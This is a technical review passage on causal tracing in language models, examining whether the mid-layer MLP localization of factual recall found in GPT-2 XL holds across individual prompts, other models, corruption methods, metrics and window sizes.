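# Whether mid-layer MLP localization extends beyond encyclopedic facts

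## What did causal tracing find for encyclopedic facts?

Causal tracing is a method for finding which internal parts of a language model carry information from a prompt to an answer. A researcher corrupts part of the prompt, restores one internal state to its original value, and measures how much the probability of the correct answer recovers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to study how GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, recalls facts such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They found that a large part of the effect passes through the feed-forward modules of the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, a small region of the network.

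Meng and colleagues traced only encyclopedic facts. Each consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Space Needle, located in, Seattle), and has one expected answer. They state that they did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from largely the same group, adds temporal reasoning and linguistic and procedural knowledge to these exclusions. Whether the same region matters for any of these is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what the original traces measured.

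### How a transformer computes its answer

GPT-2 XL is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A name can span several tokens. The network first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that also encodes the token's place in the sequence, and then revises that vector in 48 successive layers. The vector for one token after one layer is a hidden state. If *i* is the token's position and *l* the layer, one equation describes every revision:

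$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The first term on the right is the hidden state from the layer below, *a* is the contribution of the attention heads, and *m* is the contribution of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the feed-forward part of the layer. Each layer adds to the earlier state, so a hidden state is the sum of the token's initial vector and every attention and MLP contribution up to that depth.

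Attention computes its contribution from the hidden states at position *i* and at all earlier positions:

$$a_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{attn}^{(l)}\left(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(l-1)}\right)$$

This is the only route by which information moves between tokens, and in GPT-style models it runs one way, from earlier tokens to later ones. An MLP module works on a single position:

$$k = \sigma\left(A\,\gamma(h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)})\right), \qquad m_i^{(l)} = B\,k$$

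Here γ normalizes the input, and the matrix *A* and the nonlinear function σ turn it into intermediate values *k*. A second matrix, *B*, maps *k* back to the size of a hidden state. Each layer has its own *A* and *B*. Meng and colleagues treat this arrangement as a key-value memory, in which *k* is a key that identifies the subject and *B* returns the content that training has associated with that key.

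Because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, the last token of the subject is the first position where the whole name can be available. The network decodes its answer from the top-layer state at the last token of the prompt, so attention must carry whatever the network retrieves at the subject's last token forward to that position.

"Early" and "late" can refer to layer order or token order. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a comparison of memory in brains and in language models, cautions that layers are computational steps within a single prediction, whereas token order is the order of the text. A state can be at an early token and in a late layer, or the reverse.

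### Three runs of the Space Needle prompt

Causal tracing compares three runs of the network on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose correct continuation *o* is "Seattle".

In the clean run the prompt passes through undisturbed, and the researcher stores every hidden state along with the probability of "Seattle", written P[*o*].

In the corrupted run the researcher adds random Gaussian noise to the initial vectors of the subject tokens, and to no others. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. The network then runs on as usual. It still has the words "is in downtown", so the question is intact, but it has lost much of the information about which building the question concerns. The probability of "Seattle" drops to a lower value, P\*[*o*]. The size of the drop is the total effect:

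$$TE = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

The third run starts from the same noisy subject. At one chosen token and one chosen layer, the researcher overwrites the hidden state with the one stored from the clean run, and lets the remaining computation proceed from there. If the probability of "Seattle" climbs back, that state was carrying something the answer needs. The gain is the indirect effect of the state:

$$IE = P_{*,\,\mathrm{clean}\ h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

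Repeating this for every token and layer gives a grid of indirect effects for one prompt. Averaging over *N* prompts gives the average indirect effect:

$$AIE = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} IE_n$$

A high value means that restoring one clean state is enough to recover part of the answer's probability while the rest of the subject stays damaged. Other states may be able to do the same. The indirect effects of different states do not add up to the total effect, because states along one path carry much of the same information upward, and summing their effects would count it again at each layer.

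### What the traces of GPT-2 XL showed

Meng and colleagues drew their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset they built from hand-written relation templates and entities in the Wikidata knowledge base. A template such as "{} plays the sport of" becomes a prompt when a name like LeBron James fills the gap. The dataset has 21,919 records, an average of 645 per relation, which implies 34 relations. For tracing, they had GPT-2 XL continue the filled templates and kept the cases in which it named the correct object before any other capitalized word. They used the text up to that object as the prompt and sampled 1,000 such prompts.

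On this sample, the correct object had a mean probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, averaged over ten draws of noise per prompt. The paper gives the average total effect as 18.6%. These effects are differences between probabilities, so "percent" below means percentage points. Layers are numbered 0 to 47.

| Restored in the corrupted run | Token position | Layer of the peak | AIE |
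|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7% |
| MLP outputs of ten adjacent layers | Last subject token | 17 (center) | 6.6% |
| Attention outputs of ten adjacent layers | Last subject token | not given | 1.6% |
| Attention outputs of ten adjacent layers | Last prompt token | 32 (center) | about 8.0% |

Causal tracing found two regions with strong effects. Meng and colleagues call the first the late site, which lies at the last token of the prompt in the upper layers. They did not find it surprising, because the network produces its answer from that position, and restoring the topmost state there fully recovers the clean prediction for any fact. Their discovery was the early site, at the last token of the subject. Although several words may separate this token from the answer, restoring a single clean vector there recovers nearly half of the total effect, by the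 paper's headline figure.

The main text gives an AIE of 8.7% at layer 15, but the appendix gives an average score of 15.0% after the same restoration, which is only about 6.5 points above the corrupted baseline. The appendix also gives 15.0% for the MLP windows, which is consistent with the reported 6.6%, so one of the two 15.0% entries may be an error. The peak is at the same location in the main text and the appendix, but its height is uncertain by about two points.

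The MLP and attention figures come from a coarser intervention than the hidden-state figure. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention module had almost no effect, as expected if a hidden state is a sum of many small contributions. Meng and colleagues therefore restored ten layers at a time, from four below the plotted layer to five above it, so the MLP peak "at layer 17" covers layers 13 to 22. The 6.6% figure for MLP modules can be compared with the 1.6% for attention because both come from windows of the same width at the same token, and the MLP effect is about four times as large. But neither number measures the effect of one layer, and the window limits how precisely the peak can be located. The choice of window and noise also matters. Averaging across prompts blurs the depth further, because single prompts can peak at other layers and even at other tokens.

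### Severed tracing

Restoring a window of clean MLP outputs is enough to partly recover the answer, but this doesn't explain why restoring a hidden state works. The clean state at layer 5, for example, might already contain the fact, or it might contain only a clean version of the name, which modules in higher layers then use to retrieve the fact.

Meng and colleagues separated these possibilities by cutting the MLP modules out of the path. They recorded the MLP outputs at the last subject token during the corrupted run. They then restored a clean hidden state at that token, as before, but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Any indirect effect that remains reaches the answer without passing through those modules.

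With the MLP modules frozen, restoring a state in the lowest layers lost its effect, while restoring one in the higher layers worked almost as well as without the freeze. So the low states matter because of what the MLP modules later do with them, and that processing is complete by the higher layers. The changeover came at about layer 18. Freezing attention at the same token instead produced no comparable gap.

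The follow-up study repeated the test on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, using 501 facts that GPT-J predicts correctly. The ordinary trace also showed a strong effect of attention in the lowest layers at the last subject token. Freezing attention barely changed the traced effects, while freezing the MLP modules made a large difference that shrank after layer 8. Meng and colleagues concluded that the early attention probably assembles the pieces of the subject's name and that MLP modules in layers 3 to 8 recall the fact.

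The positive half of this evidence is stronger than the negative half. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, argue that severing understates attention. They severed the layers in which each component's effect was most concentrated and measured what share of the AIE disappeared (rounded to whole percents):

| Model | Fall after severing MLP | Fall after severing attention |
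|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | none |

The last two models had shown high attention effects under ordinary restoration, but severing attention changed very little. Choe and colleagues explain this by the many alternative paths through which attention can route information. The design of the test also suggests a simpler reason. Restoring one state at the last subject token leaves the other subject tokens corrupted, so attention at that position would mostly collect damaged information anyway, and freezing it at its corrupted value changes little. The small gap for attention is therefore only weak evidence that attention does not matter, while the large gap for MLP modules is good evidence that they do.

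### The same facts in other models

Meng and colleagues traced several other GPT models, from GPT-2 Medium to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The MLP modules at the last subject token had a strong effect in all of them, although the layers where it peaked differed between models. Later work has extended the comparison to other model families, still using CounterFact prompts.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two ordinary language models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. A diffusion language model fills in masked tokens in a text over several steps, and its attention runs in both directions, so the last subject token loses its privilege of being the first place where the full name is available. Because clean and corrupted probabilities vary so much between models, they normalized the effect for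 each fact before averaging:

$$100 \times \frac{P_{\mathrm{restored}}(o) - P_{\mathrm{corrupted}}(o)}{P_{\mathrm{clean}}(o) - P_{\mathrm{corrupted}}(o)}$$

All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLP modules, and a late site dominated by attention. The diffusion models' peaks were weaker and more spread out, even among facts matched for clean probability. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a second, coarser measurement for LLaDA, in which restoring MLP outputs at the subject tokens recovered an effect of 0.917 for layers 0 to 8 and 0.207 for layers 18 to 25. The early site's presence in models with two-way attention supports the original finding, since the site could otherwise have been a by-product of left-to-right processing.

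The studies disagree about the Qwen models. Choe and colleagues ran restoration experiments on 17 models with 100 correctly answered facts. GPT and LLaMA models mostly showed the familiar MLP peak, but Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model distilled onto Qwen showed high effects in the lowest attention layers. To get around the weakness of severing, Choe and colleagues then set each component's output to zero over five consecutive layers at the last subject token, and counted how many of the model's 50 top-ranked tokens were related to the subject. Zeroing early attention in the Qwen models lowered that count sharply. They concluded that these models store a substantial portion of their facts in early attention. Park and Jo also saw an early attention effect in the larger Qwen2.5-7B, but it was secondary to an MLP site.

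It seems premature to treat the Qwen result as evidence of where facts are stored. If early attention gathers the pieces of a name at its last token, blocking that attention leaves the network with only a fragment of the name, and related words will disappear from the output wherever the facts are stored. The count also includes any word related to the subject, so it does not test recall of a particular object. The result does show that the balance between attention and MLPs at the last subject token varies across model families, so a difference between two kinds of knowledge is hard to interpret if the traces come from different models.

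The label "mid-layer" is even looser about depth. For encyclopedic facts, it generally means somewhere in the lower half of the network. The peak in GPT-2 XL is about a third of the way up, and the critical range in GPT-J is in the lowest third. Park and Jo refer to "early-to-mid" layers, and Choe and colleagues refer to early layers.

### A hypothesis in three parts

From the traces of GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues proposed what they call the localized factual association hypothesis. MLP modules in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and put out remembered properties of it. Their outputs accumulate in the hidden state, and attention in the higher layers copies the sum to the last token of the prompt. The claim has three separable parts:

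- the component that recalls the fact is the MLP module, with attention doing the transport;
- the depth is a range of middle layers;
- the token position is the last token of the subject.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also conjectures that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well. This conjecture is about weights, and tracing intervenes only on activations, so the paper tests it by rewriting the weights of a single layer.

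Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, which limits what the early site can do. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the words indicating that a location should follow come after the subject, so no state at the subject's last token can depend on them. The MLP modules there can at most make properties of the Space Needle available, perhaps including its city, and the model must select the city later. This fits the wording of the hypothesis, which refers to properties about the subject, but it means that the early site alone cannot determine the answer. The restriction does not apply to templates that put the relation first, such as "The headquarters of {} is in".

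Another kind of knowledge can fit one part of the hypothesis but not another. Mid-layer MLP modules might carry it, but at a verb instead of a subject. Or the last subject token might matter because of attention heads rather than MLPs. Saying only that some type of knowledge "is localized in mid-layer MLPs" would hide these differences, so it is more useful to test component, depth and position separately.

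The sample has features that other kinds of knowledge lack, and any of them could be responsible for the pattern. It includes only prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, partly because the method needs a correct answer whose probability can fall. This excludes everything the model recalls wrongly or not at all. The filter does not select for high confidence, since the correct answer's mean probability in the clean run is 27.0%.

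Each prompt also has a single correct object, which is usually very short. Park and Jo found that 20,534 of the 20,877 target objects they counted in CounterFact are one token long for LLaMA. A single probability can represent the whole answer when it is one token long, but it works less well when the answer is a judgment of plausibility, a number with several digits, or an object that changes with the year.

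Each prompt also has a named entity as its subject, with a definite last token. A commonsense statement about what people do with umbrellas has a grammatical subject but no name for the network to look up, and in an arithmetic problem it is unclear which token should count as the subject. Finally, each prompt requires one retrieval. "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands" requires two, and the entity for the second lookup, France, is not in the prompt, so it has no last token at which an early site could form.

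## Do individual prompts show the same peak as the average?

The early site in GPT-2 XL appears in an average over 1,000 prompts. Meng and colleagues also print traces of single prompts in their appendix, and some differ considerably from the average. In some prompts the strong effect is at an earlier token of the subject's name, and in others no token of the name has a strong effect. One figure shows five typical and five atypical traces, but these are illustrations, so the even split doesn't show how common the exceptions are.

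### Names whose last token matters little

When GPT-2 XL recalls that Microsoft developed NTFS, a file system, the decisive MLP outputs are at the last letter of the acronym, as the average would suggest. In a very similar sentence about Windows Media Player, they are at "Windows", and the last words of the name matter little. Some of the information also seems to pass through attention at "Media". When the model recalls that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo, only the first word of the name matters. When it recalls where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive word is "Madame".

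In each of these exceptions, an early part of the name may be enough to determine the answer. "Windows" identifies Microsoft whatever follows it, whereas no single letter of "NTFS" does. If that is the explanation, the lookup happens at the first token where the name so far is enough, which is often the last token but not always. The Windows trace would then contradict the hypothesis's claim about token position but agree with its claim about the component, since the decisive modules are still MLPs.

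By contrast, the title "Madame" can't identify the person. It does make a French place of death a good guess, so GPT-2 XL may have answered correctly without recalling anything about her. Keeping only prompts that the model completes correctly does not remove such guesses.

A prompt about a musician differs even more from the average. GPT-2 XL gives the correct answer, the piano, with low confidence, and no run of MLP outputs inside the name appears decisive. The model seems to rely on the word "performing" in the rest of the prompt. Adding noise to the name leaves that word intact, so the noise probably lowers the answer's probability only slightly, leaving little for any restoration at the name to recover.

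Meng and colleagues also repeated the severed trace on single prompts. In the five typical prompts, freezing the MLP outputs had the same effect as in the average. In one of the atypical prompts, restoring the clean state at the last subject token made the correct answer less likely, but restoring it at an earlier token of the same name had a strong positive effect.

### The best place in each prompt and the best place overall

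The appendix summarizes the same traces in two ways. The first takes the probability of the correct answer at each prompt's best place and averages these across prompts. The second averages the probability across prompts at each place and reports the highest average. The gap between the two gives a rough idea of how much prompts differ.

| Restored in the corrupted run | Best place in each prompt | Best fixed place |
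|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs of ten adjacent layers | 23.6% (any token) | 15.0% |
| Attention outputs of ten adjacent layers | 19.4% (any token) | 16.5% |
| One hidden state | 19.5% (last subject token only) | 15.0% |

These figures are probabilities after restoration, not gains over the corrupted baseline of 8.47%. The clean probability is 27.0%, so restoring the best MLP window in each prompt recovers about 82% of the average drop in probability, while restoring the best fixed window recovers about 35%. Taken at face value, the peak in the average reflects less than half of the effect that restoring MLP outputs can have in individual prompts.

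The 23.6% figure is biased upward, however, because it is a maximum over many noisy measurements, and a maximum tends to fall where the error is positive. A ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model has 480 windows. If none of them had any real effect and their errors were independent, the largest measured effect would still be about three standard errors above zero. Neighboring windows overlap, which reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. A researcher could avoid it by choosing the best window with half of the noise draws and measuring its effect with the other half.

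The maximum also covers every token, including the prompt's last token. In some prompts, the best MLP window may therefore be at the late site, and its effect would not be evidence about recall at the subject.

The attention figures offer a partial check on the upward bias. They come from the same number of windows, so selection should inflate them too. But choosing the best place in each prompt adds only 2.9 points for attention, compared with 8.6 for MLP outputs. Unless the MLP measurements are much noisier, some of the MLP difference must reflect real variation between prompts.

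The hidden-state figures help to separate depth from token position, because that search covered only the layers at the last subject token. Letting the layer vary between prompts adds 4.5 points by the appendix's figures, or about 2.3 if the main text's AIE of 8.7% is correct. Part of that gain is again a selection effect. It seems likely that the best layer at this token varies only moderately between prompts, and that much of the larger MLP difference comes from prompts whose best window is at another token.

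### Peaks at different layers

An average can have a shape that none of its prompts has. Suppose three prompts each have an effect of 0.30, one in layers 10 to 14, one in layers 15 to 19 and one in layers 20 to 24, with no effect elsewhere. Only one prompt has an effect at each layer from 10 to 24, so the average is a plateau of 0.10 across fifteen layers, although each prompt's effect is 0.30 and spans only five.

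In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) recorded the layer where the effect of restoring MLP outputs peaked for each of 652 CounterFact facts in the 28-layer GPT-J. They restored five layers at a time and took the largest effect at any token as each layer's value. Many of the peaks fell outside layers 4 to 9, the range suggested by the average, including some at layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20.

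Some of this spread probably comes from the measurement. The curve shows the largest effect at any token, so a peak at layers 16 to 20 may belong to the late site. The window also distorts the ends of the curve. With a ten-layer window, the value at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, but the value at layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, which favors layer 5. Hase and colleagues show that peaks move outward toward the first and last layers as the window shrinks.

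Many of the facts were also hard to trace. Hase and colleagues counted a fact as known if the correct object appeared anywhere in the first 36 tokens that GPT-J generated, even if it was not a likely next token. For another experiment, they required the correct object to have a probability of at least 0.02 before noise was added, and only 489 of the 652 facts passed. Tracing can show only a small effect for the remaining quarter, and the peak of such a small effect could easily be due to chance.

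Most of the curves also lack a sharp peak. Hase and colleagues called a fact concentrated if at most three layers besides the peak had at least half of the peak effect. Only 74 of the 652 facts met this test. The test is stricter than it looks, because an effect that came from a single layer would appear at full strength in all five windows containing that layer, and the fact would fail. Still, if a curve has a broad top, a small error can move its highest point by several layers. The distribution is good evidence that the measured peak varies from fact to fact, but much weaker evidence that GPT-J recalls those facts at correspondingly different depths. Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing has helped reveal the role of early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token.

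The measured peak also varies between wordings of one fact. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, present a graphical tool for tracing and editing single facts, and use it on GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Expected answer | Layer found by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
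| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | Seattle | 14 |

The first and third prompts in the table are identical up to the end of "The Eiffel Tower", so in the clean run GPT-2 XL produces the same hidden states and MLP outputs at the name in both. The traces still peak four layers apart. The difference must come from how the later tokens use those outputs, from the random noise, or from a peak at a token outside the name. It can't come from the model retrieving the tower's location at a different depth when it processes the name.

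Benz and colleagues conclude that the traces tend to converge on a similar region but do not reliably identify a single layer, and that the variation needs deeper study. A few hand-picked facts can support about that much. The layers in the table all fit a broad middle region. If the traces used ten-layer windows, as the original traces did, even the windows for the peaks at layers 12 and 20 would both include layers 16 and 17. A trace for Elon Musk's birthplace, which Benz and colleagues mention in passing, peaked at layer 7 and fits less well.

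The Space Needle prompts also show that information can be present in a model's intermediate states without being part of the recalled fact. Benz and colleagues converted these states into rankings of possible next tokens and found "Seattle" in the top ten at layers 2 and 3 for the two prompts ending in "downtown". The effect disappeared when they moved "downtown" to the start of the sentence. They suspect a simple association between the two words. Such an association should have little effect on causal tracing results, because "downtown" stays intact in the corrupted run and its contribution is already in the baseline.

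*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) suggests that the layers within a group contribute noisy, redundant estimates of the same quantity, which might explain why peaks vary from prompt to prompt within a region. If this holds at the early site, which layer comes out highest in a given prompt would be close to arbitrary. The tracing evidence for this is thin. The study ran one prompt with the answer "Seattle" through six models, and only Pythia-12B gave a usable result, because the smaller models gave "Seattle" a negligible probability even in the clean run.

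### Prompts with unequal weight

Another problem with averaging raw probabilities is that confident prompts count for more. Suppose that in one prompt, noise lowers the answer's probability by 0.60 and restoring layer 17 recovers all of it. In nine other prompts, noise lowers the probability by only 0.05 and restoring layer 30 recovers all of it. No other restoration has any effect.

| Average over the ten prompts | Layer 17 | Layer 30 |
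|---|---|---|
| Probability recovered | 0.06 | 0.045 |
| Share of each prompt's loss recovered | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The raw average in this example peaks at layer 17, although nine of the ten prompts peak at layer 30. Real data can be similarly imbalanced. Hase and colleagues show a Space Needle trace where noise lowers the probability of the answer from 0.923 to 0.001. In a raw average, that one prompt could outweigh more than forty facts combined if each had a clean probability below 0.02.

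Park and Jo avoid this problem with their normalized AIE, which gives every fact the same weight. The early MLP site still appears in all four of their models. They traced facts from Knowns, a separate collection of 1,209 facts from Meng and colleagues, and used only those that each model completed correctly.

They also checked directly whether facts with a low clean probability peak elsewhere. They divided each model's facts into thirds by clean probability and averaged each third separately. The table gives the highest average share of the loss recovered at the last subject token:

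| Model | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 72.6% | 65.4% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 68.9% | 77.0% |
| LLaDA (diffusion) | 17.7% | 16.7% | 31.0% |
| Dream (diffusion) | 33.6% | 34.1% | 52.6% |

In all four models, every third of the prompts peaked in the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token. This is strong evidence that a few confident prompts did not create the early site, at least in these models. If the less confident facts had peaked elsewhere, as in the ten-prompt example, the average for the lowest third would have peaked elsewhere too.

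Normalizing magnifies small errors when it divides by a small loss. If noise lowers the probability by 0.01, an error of 0.01 changes the result by 100 percentage points. For this reason, Park and Jo left out facts with a clean probability below 0.1 when they compared models at similar levels of confidence. The results could still be unstable. For LLaMA, the peak was 45% among the 32 facts with a clean probability between 0.2 and 0.3, but 71% in both neighboring groups.

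A high average share also limits how much individual prompts can differ. LLaMA's confident facts average 85.9%, so if no prompt recovers more than its whole loss, at most about 28% of the prompts can recover less than half. Most of these prompts must therefore have a strong effect where the average peaks. LLaDA's low average of 17.7%, by contrast, could come from a small effect in every prompt, or from a complete recovery in fewer than a fifth of them and none in the rest.

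For the same reason, Park and Jo's conclusion that the diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions seems too strong. They base it on these models' weaker and broader peaks. They may be right, but sharp peaks at different layers can also average to a low, broad peak, as in the three-prompt example, and comparing facts of equal confidence does not rule this out. Plotting the distribution of peaks over single facts, as Hase and colleagues did for GPT-J, would help to decide between the two explanations.

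### What an average can establish

Noise in single traces is a plausible explanation for many of these exceptions, and averaging reduces it. The corruption is random, and a trace with a small total effect may have no meaningful peak. But if the peaks of single prompts were scattered evenly over the network, their average would be roughly flat. The average for GPT-2 XL has a clear peak at the last subject token, so the prompts share a tendency that needs explaining, even if it is stronger in some than in others.

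Two methods that don't add noise to the subject support the same tendency. Park and Jo also set MLP outputs to zero in LLaDA and Dream, and separately used gradients to estimate how strongly each MLP output affected the answer. They ranked the layers by average effect under each method, and the rankings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with those from causal tracing. The averaged early site in these models is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the noise used in causal tracing.

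Meng and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals around their averages, and the difference between peak and non-peak effects is statistically significant at both the early and the late site. Another sample of similar prompts would therefore very probably give an average with peaks at the same two sites, but a typical prompt need not have both. Suppose that 11% of 1,000 prompts had an effect of 60 points at a given site and the rest had none. The average would be 6.6 points, the same as the MLP peak in GPT-2 XL, and its 95% interval would run from about 5.4 to 7.8, well above zero. A larger sample would narrow the interval without making the prompts any more alike.

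A small average can also hide large effects in some cases. *Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Mediation Effects in a Hypertension Treatment Trial* (2025) found that lower levels of protein in the urine accounted for little of the benefit of blood-pressure treatment on average, but for a meaningful part of it in a subgroup of patients with worse kidney function. Likewise, the average attention effect of 1.6 points at the last subject token could combine many prompts with no effect and some with a large one.

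The intervals may also be too narrow if they treat the 1,000 prompts as independent. The prompts come from templates for a few dozen relations, and prompts that share a template may well peak in the same place. If the peak differs between relations, the sample provides less evidence about its location than 1,000 independent prompts would.

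## How far does the peak depend on the prompt format and the tracing settings?

The mid-layer peak in GPT-2 XL was found using Gaussian noise on the subject, windows of ten MLP layers, and recovery measured in probability. Other choices would have been just as reasonable. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied all three on similar facts in the same model and found that the height of the peak depended heavily on them.

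### Noise or another subject

The main alternative to adding noise is to replace the subject with a different real one. To trace "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a researcher can use "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of" as the corrupted prompt, copy in states from the Eiffel Tower run, and see whether "Paris" becomes more likely. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

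Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 such pairs from the collections of Meng and colleagues and used each prompt in both roles. GPT-2 XL gave the correct answers a mean probability of 49.0%, higher than for the facts in the original sample. Zhang and Nanda then restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at the last subject token. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, and GPT-2 Large showed a similar disparity.

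Zhang and Nanda suggest that noise puts the network into states unlike any that occurred in training, which may break mechanisms unrelated to the missing information. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 Small should continue "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads at the last token copy the name across, and in clean prompts they give "Mary" 58% of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads switched to "John", the right answer to the altered sentence. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads gave 26% of their attention to "Mary" and 21% to "John". Restoring the heads that normally steer this copying then recovered the whole preference for "Mary" after replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

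This is good evidence that noise can cause unintended disruption, but weaker evidence that such disruption creates the MLP peak for facts, because the task involves attention heads in a smaller model and no factual recall. Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory.

Replacement may also be a harder test. In a noisy run, little competes with the restored MLP outputs, but in a replacement run, every other layer and token still carries information about Kinkakuji, which favors "Kyoto". It is also a narrower test, because both subjects are landmarks and only the information that distinguishes them is missing. A weak peak under replacement therefore shows that five MLP layers at one token cannot override consistent information about Kinkakuji from the rest of the network, though those layers may still carry a good deal of information about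 the tower.

Corrupting the prompt with noise does not always give a sharper peak than replacing tokens. Zhang and Nanda traced arithmetic in GPT-J by restoring single MLP layers at the last token of the prompt. For addition and subtraction, the effect was up to four times as concentrated with token replacement as with noise, while for multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same concentration. The choice of corruption could therefore determine which of two kinds of knowledge looks more localized.

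Meng and colleagues varied only the noise in their own checks. In one they matched it to the mean and covariance of real token vectors, and in another they drew it from a uniform distribution. Both lowered the answer's probability enough for tracing, though the effects were smaller than with the original noise. Noise with one standard deviation instead of three hardly lowered the probability, which left almost nothing to recover. They conclude that causal tracing is robust to the noise configuration. That seems fair for noise, but a random vector with realistic statistics is still not a name, and the checks do not address the disagreement between noise and replacement.

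Researchers' methods still differ. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that researchers don't agree on how to disable a component, with some adding noise and others inserting zeros. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025), a study of how irrelevant context misleads language models, and Park and Jo (2026) both used the original noise level. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which examines a transformer that finds mathematical formulas, substituted values from realistic inputs because noise causes a shift away from the training distribution. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend trying a range of corrupted prompts, since each gives different information.

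### Probability or logit difference

A logit is the raw score that the network gives a possible next token before it turns all the scores into probabilities. The logit difference *LD* is the score of the correct answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one, such as "Paris" minus "Kyoto". Zhang and Nanda express recovery as a share of what the corruption removed:

$$\frac{LD_{\mathrm{restored}} - LD_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{LD_{\mathrm{clean}} - LD_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}$$

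Probability does not rise in proportion to the logit difference. Suppose only two answers are possible and corruption has lowered the logit difference to −4, which gives the correct answer a probability of 1.8%. Restoring one state adds 2 to the difference and raises the probability to 11.9%. Restoring a different state instead adds 4 and raises it to 50%. The second state has twice the effect in logits but almost five times the effect in probability, so it stands out much more in a plot of probabilities than in a plot of logit differences.

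The measure also affects the hypothesis's claim about token position. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of restoring MLP outputs over all layers, first at the last subject token and then at the middle tokens of the name, and divided the first total by the second:

| Corruption | Measured in probability | Measured in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

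When the tracing uses noise and measures effect by logit difference, the middle of the name has a larger total effect than its last token. This counts against the claim that the last token is special, but the totals include the lowest layers. The first MLP layer of a GPT-2 model strongly influences its output whatever the task, so a total over all layers is weak evidence about the middle ones. The table also complicates the case against noise, because replacement flattens the peak across layers but makes the last token stand out more from the rest of the name by either measure.

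Another reason Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference is that probability can miss modules that work against the correct answer. Such a module should have a negative effect, but a probability cannot fall below zero. In the task with John and Mary, the correct name had a probability of only 3% after replacement, so no module could lower it by more than three percentage points. Probability missed one of two heads that suppress the correct name, while logit difference detected both.

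### One layer or several

When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP layer at a time, they found a weak peak at the last subject token or none, whichever corruption and measure they used. With the original noise, and probability as the measure, there was only a slight rise at layer 15. They also compared restoring neighboring layers together with restoring each alone and adding up the effects. Restoring three layers together gave a peak 1.40 times as high as adding up their separate effects. The ratio was 1.75 for five layers and 1.59 for ten.

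They suggest that a window of clean outputs may keep corrupted information from flowing through those layers, or that the layers may together perform a step that none can perform alone. The shape of the probability curve would also widen the gap between a window's effect and the sum of its layers' separate effects, even if the layers did not interact. In the two-answer example, two layers that each add 2 to the logit difference raise the probability by about 10 points each when patched separately, but by 48 points when patched together. The curve can't be the whole explanation, because windows typically gave at least 20% more than the sums on both measures.

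If the ratio for ten layers also held in the original sample, the ten single-layer effects behind the 6.6-point peak would add up to about 4.2 points, or 0.4 points each. This fits the negligible single-layer effects in the original traces, so it would be a mistake to think that layer 17 holds the fact.

Hase and colleagues also found that tracing effects in GPT-J grow with the number of restored layers, as well as the shift in peak location described earlier. A ten-layer window covers about a fifth of GPT-2 XL but more than a third of GPT-J, so it locates the peak less precisely in GPT-J.

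### Word order and other formats

When the subject comes first, as in "The Space Needle is in", the hidden states at the subject cannot depend on the relation. In "The capital of France is", the hidden states at "France" can depend on "capital", so the MLP modules there could in principle retrieve only the capital. CounterFact contains templates of both kinds, and the averages for GPT-2 XL combine them.

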